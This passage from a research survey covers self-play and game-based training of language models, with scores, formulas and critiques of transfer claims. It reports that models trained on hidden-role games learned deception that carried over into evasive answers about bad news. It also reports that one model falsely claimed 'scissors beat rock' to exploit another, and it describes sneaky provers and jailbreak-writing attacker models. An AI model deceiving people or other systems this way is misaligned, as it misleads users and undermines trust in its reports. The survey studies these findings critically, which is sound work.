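A more immediate problem is that entropy, which measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over different tokens, fell during self-play. As entropy falls, the model's attempts become more alike, so it is less likely to find a better method. Entropy stayed higher when the researchers stopped updating the proposer, possibly because a single network playing both roles otherwise gets twice as many updates. These experiments all used Absolute Zero on models with 3 or 7 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

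Kuba and colleagues write that once they had added the quality ratings to Language Self-Play, training could continue "effectively, indefinitely". But they report only final win rates, which don't show whether the model kept improving or training merely avoided breaking down.

Newer work extends the approach to tasks that are harder to check. *G-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to open-ended writing, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the challenger and solver. A learned judge could make self-play useful for far more of the tasks people give language models. But if all three roles come from the same model, they may share the same errors, and the judge can then approve the solver's wrong answers.

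### What would let improvement continue

The most important requirement is a check that stays reliable as the tasks get harder. Running code comes closest to meeting it, because Python can verify the output of a difficult program as easily as that of a simple one, provided the program finishes. Absolute Zero's range of tasks could still be wider, since it excludes programs with random results. Computation cannot replace evidence for questions about the physical world. Kuba and colleagues think self-play could go beyond human knowledge on such questions only once AI systems have bodies and can collect their own data.

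The proposer also needs a reward for proposing tasks worth learning. Zhao and colleagues define the ideal reward as the improvement the model is expected to gain by training on a task, and use the solve rate as a substitute that is easier to compute. A developer could measure improvement more directly by training a copy of the model on a batch of proposed tasks and testing it on separate problems. The proposer would then earn little reward for six-digit multiplication unless learning it helped the model with something else. Each batch would require a small training run, and the developer would still decide what the model should get better at by choosing the test problems.

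Chae and colleagues recommend rewarding the policy for keeping its entropy high, or encouraging the proposer to write more varied tasks. Encouraging variety also has a drawback, because the easiest way for the proposer to make tasks different is to make them strange. Language Self-Play needed its quality ratings for much the same reason.

Finally, researchers would have to run these methods for longer and on larger models. Absolute Zero's larger Coder models gained more than its smaller ones, but the largest had only 14 billion parameters, compared with DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion. Measuring pass@k throughout a long run on a much larger model would show whether the model was solving problems it couldn't solve before or only getting more reliable at ones it could already sometimes solve.

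## Training language models on competitive and hidden-role games

A model that sets its own tasks may set pointless ones. Games with fixed rules avoid this problem because neither player can change what counts as winning. But competitive games are useful for training a general assistant only if the model learns something from them that helps with other tasks. Several research groups report that it does, mostly on maths and reasoning tests and with small models that had little or no earlier post-training.

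### How SPIRAL works

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models through self-play on three two-player zero-sum games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation over resources. The Kuhn poker deck has only a Jack, a Queen and a King. Each player puts in one chip, receives one card and may bet one more chip. A player with the Jack who faces a bet should fold, since folding loses one chip and calling loses two. With the Queen, the choice depends on the probability q that the opponent is bluffing. Calling earns an average of 2q − 2(1 − q) = 4q − 2 chips and folding loses one, so calling is better if q is above 1/4.

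One model plays both sides. At each turn, the model is told which player it is and what has happened so far, and it writes out its reasoning and then a move. When the game ends, the winner gets a reward of 1 and the loser gets −1, or both get 0 for a draw. Training then adjusts the probability of everything each player wrote, including the reasoning.

The two roles may not be equally good, since moving first is an advantage in tic-tac-toe. SPIRAL therefore keeps a running average b of the rewards for each role in each game, and calculates

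b ← 0.95 × b + 0.05 × R, advantage = R − b

where R is the reward from the latest game. Suppose the first player has been averaging 0.4 and the second −0.4. Ignoring the small change in b from the latest game, a win has an advantage of 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. A draw has an advantage of −0.4 for the first player, who should have done better, and +0.4 for the second.

Without these separate averages, the model gradually stopped reasoning. The text before its moves shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its maths score fell from 35% to 12%. With the separate averages, it kept writing about 1,300 to 1,500 characters before its moves.

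The table shows average scores on eight tests, six of them in maths. For comparison, the researchers trained models to imitate 25,000 winning game records from Qwen3-32B, a larger model.

| Model | Before | After imitating game records | After SPIRAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
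| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The three base models, which had not yet been through ordinary post-training, gained 8 to 10 points even though the training contained no maths problems. The Llama model, which had already learned to follow instructions, gained only 2.0 points, and the DeepSeek model, which had learned to reason by imitating R1, gained 1.4.

Liu and colleagues think the models learned ways of reasoning that also work in maths. They had GPT-4.1 look for specific reasoning patterns in game records and maths solutions. Late in training, their model worked through separate cases in 72% of the game records and 71% of the maths solutions. Expected-value calculations like the one for the Queen appeared in 78% of the game records but only 28% of the maths solutions. These patterns became more common as maths scores rose, which fits the explanation but doesn't show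 that the patterns caused the improvement.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the opponent had to improve. Training against random moves collapsed, and training against fixed language models raised reasoning scores less than self-play did. One model won no games against its fixed opponent, Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, at step 16 but won 62.5% by step 384. They think the model learned to exploit its opponent's habits. A rising win rate could also reflect real improvement, so the reasoning scores are better evidence. The comparison also favoured self-play at the start, because the model facing Gemini had a cold start.

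### Generating more games

A model trained on three games may learn habits that suit only those games. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write new games. One model writes the rules, and a second turns them into code by filling in a template with functions that determine, for example, which moves are legal and who has won. The second model can't edit the parts of the template that assign rewards and control what each player sees, so a mistake in its code can't reveal a hidden card or make both players win.

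Code can run without errors and still implement the wrong game, for example by treating three in a row as a win when it should lose. To catch such errors, a model from a different family writes the game again from the rules alone. The system runs both versions from the same random starting points and rejects the game if any outcome differs. It also rejects games that duplicate earlier ones. It then creates variants with changed rules, such as a larger board or a ban on opening in the centre, and checks that each change affects the result of at least one test game.

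Starting from SPIRAL's three games, this produced 26 new games and 336 variants. A training run visits each variant only a few times, so a separate running average for each one would be unreliable. GameSmith instead compares each result with

baseline = (K × average of the other results + κ × prediction) / (K + κ)

Here K is the number of other plays of the same game from the same seat in the current batch. The prediction comes from earlier results in games with similar rules and sizes, and κ, set to 4, determines its weight. Suppose the batch contains five plays of a game from the same seat, so K is 4. If the other four results average 0.5 and the prediction is 0.1, the baseline is 0.3, and a win has an advantage of 0.7. A further adjustment accounts for how good the player's position was before each move.

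Before any self-play, Li and colleagues trained the models to imitate Qwen3-32B playing the new games against itself. They compared this with imitating Qwen3-32B on SPIRAL's games, and on non-game problems in maths, logic and tracking, using the same number of training tokens. The scores are averages over 13 tests.

| Model | Before | Imitation: non-game problems | Imitation: SPIRAL's games | Imitation: GameSmith's games | GameSmith's games, then self-play |
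|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| GLM-4-9B-0414 | 54.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |

Most of the improvement came from imitating a model eight times as large. For Qwen3-4B, imitation accounts for 17.0 of the 19.4 points gained, and self-play for the other 2.4. Much of the imitation gain didn't depend on games, since training on the non-game problems worked almost as well for Qwen3-4B and much better for Mistral.

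Training on more kinds of games seemed to help more than training on more records of the same games. With the same number of game records, Qwen3-4B scored 59.1 after imitating play from 4 families of games and 63.5 after imitating play from 23. With all 29 families, scores stopped rising after about 1,000 records.

### Games with hidden roles

Unlike tic-tac-toe, hidden-role games such as Werewolves depend on conversation, but their rules still determine who won. In one version, two werewolves who know each other's identity hide among four villagers. The werewolves kill someone each night, and each day everyone talks and votes to execute a player. The villagers win by eliminating both werewolves, and the werewolves win once there are at least as many of them as villagers.

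He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, trained Qwen3-4B on three such games and tested it on those and three others. The model first learned to imitate turns from 292 games won by stronger models. They then trained it with reinforcement learning in games where it played one seat, frozen copies of the imitation-trained model played its teammates, and the larger Gemma-3-27B played the other team. Each update used eight games from each of 36 starting set-ups and compared results within each group of eight, as GRPO does.

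The table shows how often the model's team beat Gemma. The playbook is strategy advice written by GPT-5 and added to the prompt.

| Qwen3-4B | Trained games | Held-out games |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.3% | 38.6% |
| Untrained, with a playbook | 41.7% | 42.8% |
| After imitation | 56.7% | 39.7% |
| After 180 steps of reinforcement learning | 81.1% | 54.4% |
| After 240 steps | 85.6% | 44.7% |
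| Second run, after 180 steps | 81.4% | 38.1% |

The second run reproduced the large gain on the trained games, but the gain on held-out games is much less certain. The 54.4% is optimistic because He and colleagues chose to report step 180, where the model did best on the held-out games. The second run reached 51.4% at step 60, but by step 180 it was slightly worse than after imitation alone. Ten shorter runs, in which the researchers didn't pick the best step, averaged 45.8%. All ten beat the imitation-trained model, so some transfer is likely, but 6 points is a more typical gain than 15.

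Against a new opponent, Qwen3.8-27B, reinforcement learning raised the model's win rate from 40.8% to 57.2% when its team had to find the hidden players. When its team had to hide, it won 37.5% of games against Qwen both before and after training, although its win rate against Gemma had risen from 51.9% to 74.4%. The model seems to have learned to reason better about evidence and to deceive in ways that worked only on Gemma.

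Some of this deception also carried over outside the games, which a developer of a general assistant would not want. Hidden players in the games told fewer outright falsehoods but more often accused players they knew to be innocent. The researchers also tested the model in conversations where an assistant has a reason to conceal bad news. Between imitation and step 240, outright lies fell from 47% to 31% of conversations, while evasions and partial lies rose from 27% to 45%. The share of truthful conversations did not change significantly.

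He and colleagues also tried self-play, with one policy controlling both teams. After 40 steps it beat Gemma 68.6% of the time in the games it had trained on, despite never having trained against Gemma. But the run collapsed near step 90, when the model began writing until it hit the length limit. Training a single seat against Gemma was more stable and more successful, the opposite of SPIRAL's finding about fixed opponents. One likely reason is that He and colleagues' model had first learned by imitation and could already win more than half its games, so it avoided a cold start. The games also had up to six players, and a policy that controls every seat changes the behaviour of its teammates and opponents with each update.

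In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) had less success with a win-or-loss reward, which didn't reliably improve play. In their version of Werewolf, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 and then fell to 0.38. A player may reason well and still lose because teammates vote badly, so the final result is a poor measure of any one message. Rewarding the model for working out who was on which team was more effective, and raised one model's accuracy in the game Avalon from about 55% to 78%. These results are preliminary, and one of the paper's curves is a placeholder until a stable run finishes.

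### Games built for a useful end

Researchers can also design a game so that playing it well is useful in itself. Transfer to unrelated tasks then matters less.

In debate, two copies of a model argue for different answers to a question, and a judge who can't easily find the answer alone picks a winner. The winner gets a reward of 1 and the loser gets −1. The idea is that a false answer should be harder to defend when an equally capable opponent is rewarded for exposing it. But minimax play only guarantees success with that judge, so if the judge trusts a confident tone, the models can learn to sound confident. Arnesen, Rein and Michael found in 2024 that training models to win debates through self-play made a language model judge somewhat more accurate on questions about long texts.

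Prover-verifier training rewards a verifier for telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. A helpful prover is rewarded when the verifier accepts its correct solution, and a sneaky prover is rewarded when the verifier accepts its incorrect one. The helpful prover therefore has to write solutions that the verifier can distinguish from the sneaky prover's. Kirchner and colleagues used a game of this kind in 2024, and according to Liu and colleagues, it made models' answers easier to follow.

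Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game*, added a conversation between a prover and a critic. The prover answers a maths question, and the critic responds. If the answer was wrong, the critic is helpful and earns 1 if the prover corrects it. If the answer was right, the critic is misleading and earns 1 if the prover abandons it. The prover doesn't know which critic it faces. It earns 1 if it ends with the right answer, plus a bonus if its first answer was also right.

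A prover that accepted every objection would benefit from every helpful critic but lose every correct answer to a misleading one, so it has to check the objection. After two rounds, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, rose from 49.4% to 51.7%. Part of this small gain may come from training on the model's own correct first attempts, which were also in the data, rather than from the game. Like RLVR, the game needs an answer key.

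In attacker-defender training, the attacker writes prompts meant to get a harmful answer and earns a reward when it succeeds, while the defender earns one for answering safely. Developers also have to reward useful answers to harmless requests, because otherwise the defender could win by refusing every request. Wang and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which such games made models much more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) reports that training both roles together produced more varied attacks and a more robust defender than training against a fixed opponent.

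The case for self-play is clearest in attacker-defender training, because real attackers adapt to a model's defences. The weak point of this training is the judge that decides which answers are harmful.

### How well the transfer claims hold up

The main results of SPIRAL and GameSmith do not compare a model trained on games with the same model trained by ordinary RLVR using the same amount of computation, which is the comparison that matters most to a developer. Li and colleagues come closest, but they match the number of tokens only for imitation. They write, correctly, that the annotated problems have no further use in the self-play stage, but the problems have known answers, so the researchers could have used them for RLVR and compared the results.

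Model size matters less in these experiments than how much training a model has already had. Qwen3's 4-billion and 8-billion base models gained about the same from SPIRAL, while models with more post-training gained little. Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with another method in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*. They trained separate board-game programs through self-play, converted the programs' searches into written reasoning, and trained language models on it. Qwen3-4B-Base's average maths score rose from 24.1 to 36.6, while that of Qwen3-8B, which already reasons at length before answering, went from 74.9 to 75.0. Having less room to improve can't fully explain why some models gained so little, because Llama-3.1-8B started at 19.5 and ended at 19.2.

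Molfetta and colleagues also replaced the expert programs with a simple rule-based bot. With explanations of the bot's moves, Qwen3-4B-Base still reached 33.9, achieving about four fifths of the full gain. Most of the maths gain therefore did not depend on superhuman play or self-play.

Some of the gain may come from learning to answer in the expected form. Before training, SPIRAL's base model won 17.5% of tic-tac-toe games against Gemini-2.0-Flash, fewer than the 24.5% won by a player choosing random moves. It won 0.2% of games at Pig Dice, in which players mainly decide whether to roll again, but training on tic-tac-toe alone raised this to 97.6%. Tic-tac-toe seems unlikely to have taught the model dice strategy, so it had probably learned to read a game prompt and reply with a valid move. The version of the model with ordinary post-training also won 97.6% of Pig Dice games, and it averaged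 57.6% across six games, close to the 59.5% of the model trained on all three of SPIRAL's games.

Learning the answer format cannot easily explain all of the gains. Liu and colleagues gave the base models worked examples on the two general reasoning tests, which should have shown them how to answer. Self-play also raised reasoning scores more than training against fixed models did, even though both used the same format. Li and colleagues also trained models on game moves with the reasoning removed, and Qwen3-4B's average fell from 45.5 to 28.8. This rules out the boxed answer as the source of the gains, but it doesn't test format alone, because the model may also have learned to answer without reasoning.

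The results also depend on the choice of tests. Six of GameSmith's 13 tests are logic or tracking puzzles, such as following objects as people swap them, which resemble keeping track of a game. After imitation, Qwen3-4B gained 28.5 points on logic but 6.7 on knowledge. In maths, the model trained on games also scored higher than the one trained on non-game problems, by 45.7 to 40.6, so the puzzles don't explain the whole result. Neither SPIRAL nor GameSmith tested whether the models became better at writing, giving advice or completing long tasks with tools.

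These tests also mostly measure how often a model is right on one attempt, so they don't show whether the training adds new abilities. Chae and colleagues raised the same question about training on self-written tasks.

Attempts to repeat SPIRAL have produced weaker results. When Li and colleagues applied its three games and training method to models already trained to imitate Qwen3-32B, self-play added 0.2 to 1.9 points. Feng, Yin and colleagues (*STRATAGEM*, 2026) ran SPIRAL's official code on Qwen3-4B-Base. After training, the model scored 45% on the AMC 2023 maths contest, compared with 50% for the untrained model, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6%.

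This is not a decisive failure to replicate, because the test has only 40 problems and the difference between 45% and 50% is two problems. Feng and colleagues also report about 30 GPU-hours for a training run, compared with about 200 for Liu and colleagues, who used 8 GPUs for about 25 hours.

Feng and colleagues argue that a win-or-loss reward reinforces habits such as "King beats Queen" just as strongly as general methods. Their own method has GPT-4 rate the reasoning in each game and changes the advantage to

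new advantage = game advantage × φ + 0.2 × ψ

where φ, from 0 to 1, measures how general the reasoning is, and ψ, from −1 to 1, measures whether it develops over the game. A win with an advantage of 0.8 counts fully if φ is 1, and not at all if φ is 0. The same multiplication applies to losses, so a player who loses with general reasoning receives a larger penalty than one who loses with game-specific reasoning. The method scored 60% on the same contest, but it gives up one of the main attractions of games, which is that no judge has to assess the play.

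### What would justify the cost at the frontier

A convincing experiment would start with a strong model that has already had extensive RLVR. One copy would continue with RLVR, and another would use part of the same compute budget to train on games. That budget would have to include the compute used to generate the games, produce the opponents' tokens and run any judge. The researchers would choose the tests and the stopping point in advance and repeat the runs several times, since the hidden-role results changed so much between runs.

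Training on games would be worthwhile if the second copy did better on work that people want done, and if its lead did not shrink as the models became larger. Even a gain of 1 or 2 points could be valuable at that level, provided that more RLVR would not have produced it too. It is unclear whether SPIRAL's 1.4-point gain on the DeepSeek model meets that condition, because nobody has reported how much the same model would have gained from another 200 GPU-hours of training on maths problems.

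Running SPIRAL for longer is unlikely to settle the question, because Liu and colleagues saw the gains level off. GameSmith's results suggest using more kinds of games instead. A narrower result could justify the cost of training for negotiation or defence against attacks. The trained model would only have to do better against people and unfamiliar models than one trained on fixed examples, without becoming less honest or refusing more harmless requests.

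## Training language models on social dilemmas

In a social dilemma, two policies can each do what is best for themselves and still both end up with a low score, whereas in a zero-sum game such as Kuhn poker, two players can't both lose chips. Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to lead language models to this low-scoring outcome, so a developer who wants a different one has to change the reward, the training partners or the learning rule.

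### Why independent learners defect

Take the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Suppose player A cooperates with probability p and player B with probability q. A's expected payoff is

U = p × 3q + (1 − p) × (5q + 1 − q) = 3pq + (1 − p)(1 + 4q)

If A cooperates slightly more often, this payoff changes at the rate

dU/dp = 3q − (1 + 4q) = −1 − q

The rate is between −1 and −2, so A always gains by cooperating less, and gains most if B always cooperates. The same is true for B. If both players learn only from their own payoffs, they end up defecting every time and earn 1 each.

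A's extra cooperation also raises B's payoff, at the rate 4 − q. Their combined payoff therefore rises at the rate 3 − 2q, which is always positive, but A's reward includes only A's loss.

Self-play has the same problem. If two copies of a policy both cooperate with probability p, each earns 1 + 3p − p² on average, which rises from 1 to 3 as p goes from 0 to 1. But the update still lowers p, because it reinforces each copy's moves according to that copy's own payoff and treats the other copy's moves as fixed.

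### What repetition changes

In a repeated game, B can respond to what A did. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability δ, and B plays tit-for-tat. If A defects once and then returns to cooperating, it earns 5 and then 0, instead of 3 and 3. Cooperating throughout is better if 3 + 3δ > 5, or δ > 2/3. A then also does better by cooperating than by defecting forever. Two tit-for-tat players are therefore in equilibrium when δ > 2/3, but two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, because neither can gain by cooperating alone.

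Whether a learner finds the better equilibrium depends on how its partner already behaves. Let r be the probability that B cooperates after A cooperates, minus the probability that B cooperates after A defects. If A's own later moves don't depend on the past, cooperating now lowers A's payoff by 1 + q in this round and adds an expected δ × r × (4 − p) from the next. With p and q at 0.5 and δ at 0.9, A gains from cooperating only if r is above 0.48. Ordinary reinforcement learning can therefore teach A to cooperate with a partner that already reciprocates strongly.

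B has much less reason to start reciprocating if A doesn't adapt during a game. The benefit of punishing A then comes only in later games, once A's parameters have changed, and B's update doesn't include that benefit because it counts only the rewards from the current game.

Experiments with language models fit this account. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained two copies of a small Gemma model independently on 20-round games, and both learned to defect. They then replaced one copy with a "shaper", which updated only after its partner had updated several times, so it could learn how its play affected the partner's learning. The shaper learned to steer its partner into an outcome that the shaper could exploit. In a cooperative version of the game, it steered both players towards better results.

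Ordinary reinforcement learning can also produce cooperation if the partners are varied enough. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained small sequence models on 100-round games. The models played half their games against another learner and half against randomly chosen simple strategies, and had to work out from the play which kind of partner they faced. They learned to cooperate, but when the researchers told them who the partner was, or removed the simple strategies, they learned to defect.

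Weis and colleagues explain this by arguing that varied partners teach a model to adapt during a game, which leaves it open to extortion. In extortion, the other player makes cooperation the model's best response while keeping a larger share of the points. When two learning models try to extort each other, each pushes the other towards cooperating. The researchers haven't shown that this works for large language models, which already adapt to what they read but start with many other tendencies.

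### Three games for language models

Piche and colleagues tested whether those habits would keep language models from learning to defect. They used three games of ten rounds each, the first of which was the disguised prisoner's dilemma.

In the second, Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each player values an item at 1 or 10 points, and both can see all the values. They simultaneously state how many of each item they want, and if they ask for more of an item than there are, they share it in proportion to their requests. Suppose there are ten hats, worth 10 points each to A and 1 each to B. If both ask for all ten, each gets five, so A earns 50 points and B earns 5. If B asks for none, A earns 100. Being greedy gains B 5 points and reduces A's score by 50, but in another category the roles are reversed.

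The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds private information and conversation. Each player is dealt rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10 points, while the other values each at 1. Each player sends one message before both request coins. They see each other's hands and requests before the next round, so they can detect a lie and respond to it.

The researchers trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with multi-agent GRPO, which applies GRPO's comparison between attempts to each player's own payoff. GRPO normally compares several answers to the same prompt, but in a conversation the prompt includes everything both players have said, and sampling new answers at every turn would take too much computation. Piche and colleagues instead played several complete games from the same random seed, so that the hands and item values were identical. The advantage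 at round t in game k of a group of K is

Aₜ⁽ᵏ⁾ = Gₜ⁽ᵏ⁾ − average of Gₜ in the other K − 1 games

where G is the player's discounted payoff from that round on. If four games from one seed give a player 60, 50, 50 and 40 points, the first has an advantage of 60 − 46.7 = 13.3. Because the player held the same hands in all four, that advantage can't be the result of a luckier deal.

All the models learned to be greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, they tended to cooperate at first and earned more than the greedy payoff, but their payoffs fell to that level during training. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other honestly which hand they held, then both asked for all the coins. The known final round doesn't seem to explain the result, since making the games random in length made no difference.

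Some models trained against a partner that didn't learn began to misstate the game's rules. The Qwen model that exploited GPT-OSS-120B sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, to present itself as the player who valued the coins more. GPT-OSS-120B accepted the claim and spent its reasoning on arithmetic. In a single run, another model learned a similar trick against GPT-5 nano after about 150 training steps. Both opponents were set to low reasoning effort, so the experiments don't show whether they would be as easy to fool if they reasoned for longer.

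### From LOLA to Advantage Alignment

Opponent shaping is a family of methods that take account of the partner's learning. In Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), from 2018, A chooses its parameters to maximise

V_A(θ_A, θ_B + Δθ_B)

Here V_A is A's expected return, and Δθ_B is the step B is about to take to improve its own return. In a one-round dilemma this doesn't help, because A's cooperation strengthens B's incentive to defect. In a repeated game, A can respond to B's earlier moves, and if A rewards cooperation, B's next learning step will be towards cooperating. LOLA learned tit-for-tat this way.

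LOLA has to calculate how each of A's parameters affects the gradient for each of B's, so the number of calculations grows with the square of the number of parameters. Two models with 7 billion parameters each have 4.9 × 10¹⁹ pairs of parameters, and even two add-ons with 3 million parameters each have 9 trillion. Garcia Segura and colleagues point out that LOLA's estimates are noisy, and that it assumes A knows how B learns and looks only one step ahead.

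Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a cheaper way to get a similar effect. They assume that B is more likely to choose an action the higher its expected return. A can then encourage B's helpful actions by making them pay off for B, and ordinary advantages are enough to calculate how. A's advantage in round t becomes

A's advantage + βγ × (B's advantage) × (sum over earlier rounds k of γ^(t−k) × A's advantage in round k)

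The first term is what ordinary reinforcement learning uses. The sum measures how well the game has gone for A so far, with more weight on recent rounds because γ is below 1. B's advantage shows whether the current round is good for B. Their product rewards A for helping B if the game has gone well for A, and for hurting B if it has gone badly. The constant β sets the weight of this product.

For example, if both players have been cooperating half the time in the prisoner's dilemma, each averages 2.25 points. If A now cooperates, A's advantage is −0.75 and B's is +1.75, counting only the current round's payoffs and averaging over the partner's possible moves. Defecting reverses both signs. A's average advantage in the previous round was +1.75 if B cooperated and −1.75 if B defected. With β at 0.5 and γ at 0.9, the size of the extra term is 0.5 × 0.9 × 1.75 × (0.9 × 1.75) = 1.24.

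| B's previous move | A's move now | A's own advantage | Extra term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | −0.75 | +1.24 | +0.49 |
| Cooperate | Defect | +0.75 | −1.24 | −0.49 |
| Defect | Cooperate | −0.75 | −1.24 | −1.99 |
| Defect | Defect | +0.75 | +1.24 | +1.99 |

The ordinary advantage would make both defecting moves more likely. When the extra term is added, A instead learns to copy B's previous move, a strategy called tit-for-tat.

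If β is too small, the players become greedy as before. Piche and colleagues found that if it is too large, a model can increase the extra term by doing badly itself, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one. They used 0.5 for the prisoner's dilemma, 1 for Split No-Comm and 2 for Trust-and-Split.

The method also requires the partner's advantages during training. These are easy to get in self-play, where one developer runs both players, but a company is unlikely to get them from a competitor. The trained model doesn't need them when it plays.

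### What Advantage Alignment achieved

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with this method, using eight random seeds for each game. In half of the games, the opponent came from a buffer of earlier versions of the model. In the table, the first number is the first-named player's score per round. The cooperative players follow a fixed rule in Split No-Comm, and in Trust-and-Split they are models trained on the sum of both payoffs. The 127.5 follows from the rules of the game.

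| Players | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy with greedy | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Cooperative with greedy | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with greedy | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment with cooperative | 134 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Cooperative with cooperative | 127.5 each | 49.9 each |

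When playing each other, the models trained with Advantage Alignment gained most of the benefits of cooperation. They lost little to greedy players, and they took advantage of players who always cooperated. In the prisoner's dilemma they followed something close to tit-for-tat. When the researchers trained a new model against a frozen copy of one of these models, the new model learned to cooperate because it found no way to exploit its partner.

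The researchers then removed one part of the method at a time and compared average scores in self-play over three seeds.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without the buffer | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| Without the shared-seed baseline | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| Without the extra term | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

The extra term was necessary in every game. The buffer mattered only in Split No-Comm, and the shared seeds only in Trust-and-Split, where the private hands make the payoffs noisy. The buffer alone did not produce cooperation, although Weis and colleagues found that varied partners were enough to do so. The results may differ because old versions of the same model are much more alike than strategies drawn at random.

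The method is not yet reliable. Two of the eight runs ended in greedy play in both Split No-Comm and Trust-and-Split. Duque and colleagues prove that the extra term does not move players away from a Nash equilibrium, so it doesn't help a pair that already always defects. When Piche and colleagues tried Olmo3, another 7-billion-parameter model, with the same settings on Trust-and-Split, all three runs broke down after about 400 steps and the model's output became malformed. They had not adjusted the settings for Olmo3, so these failures show that the method is fragile but don't rule out that it could work on other models.

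All three games also have only two players. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version of the formula for larger groups, with one extra term for each of the other players.

Duque and colleagues had already tested the method on small networks in a video game where seven agents harvest apples that stop growing back if too few are left. Their best run scored 1.63 on a normalised scale, and no other method scored above 0.94.

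### Rewarding the total, or a moral rule

A simpler way to get cooperation is to reward each player with the sum of both payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating raises that sum from 5 to 6 if the partner cooperates and from 2 to 5 if the partner defects. The policy therefore learns to cooperate unconditionally instead of punishing a partner that defects. In the table above, a model trained this way scored 17.5 to a greedy player's 50.6. Duque and colleagues saw the same failure in small networks, which kept cooperating while selfish players exploited them.

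*Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) used rewards based on two moral theories. The utilitarian reward is the sum of the payoffs, so it leads to the same unconditional cooperation. The deontological reward depends on the action itself, and penalises a model for defecting against a partner who has just cooperated. This rule allows retaliation but doesn't reward it, so on its own it doesn't train the model to protect itself.

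For comparison, the researchers trained a model on its own payoffs, which in their version of the game were 4, 3, 1 and 0 points. It learned to defect even against tit-for-tat, where constant defection earns 4 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, while constant cooperation earns 3 in every round. Further training with moral rewards could undo this selfish training.

Tennant and colleagues also tested their models on four other games and on unrelated prompts, and some of the moral strategies carried over to the other games. Those games have the same simple form as the training game, so the result provides little evidence about how a model would behave in a long negotiation. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that the moral behavior would carry over. It tested existing models, which often failed to follow a moral norm when following it meant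 losing points, even if the prompt made the moral issue explicit.

Developers can also train this behaviour without games. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on examples generated from a formula for the preferences of a selfish or moral player. A fairly small set of examples changed the model's choices substantially, though its actions did not always match its stated beliefs about the other player.

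### Why these games are rarely a training signal

If laboratories leave social dilemmas out of their main training, none has published its reasons for doing so, but several reasons are plausible.

The payoffs are arbitrary. Piche and colleagues used 5, 3, 1 and 0, while *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 3, 2, 1 and 0. Cooperating is the best response to tit-for-tat only if the chance of another round is above 2/3 with the first set, 1/2 with the second, and 1/3 with Tennant and colleagues' payoffs. A model trained on one set could therefore learn to cooperate in situations where it would learn to defect if trained on another. Developers can vary the numbers during training and state them in the prompt, so that the model has to take them into account. Assigning numbers to a real dispute between two businesses is much harder.

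A more serious difficulty is that an assistant acts for a user and has no payoff of its own. Suppose two users' agents play a single round of Trust-and-Split. If they cooperate, the user who values the coins more gets all ten and earns 100 points, while the second user gets nothing. If both agents are greedy, the second user gets 5 points. The second user's agent therefore makes its own user worse off by cooperating, without that user's agreement. Both users would gain over many rounds with changing roles, but many real negotiations happen only once.

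The payoff table can also leave out people who are affected. If two shops' agents both keep prices high, they are cooperating with each other at their customers' expense. A developer who rewards cooperation in general may also be rewarding this.

Another reason is that the famous games are already in the training text. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Some prompts presented the game as a situation such as a trade negotiation, without game-theory terms, but the models still seemed to recognise the structure and wrote game-theoretic strategies. This makes it hard to tell whether a model trained on such a game has learned something from it or is recalling earlier training text. The overlap is a weaker argument against the training itself, since the models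 that Piche and colleagues trained with ordinary multi-agent GRPO all became greedy, even though their earlier training text covered cooperative strategies such as tit-for-tat.

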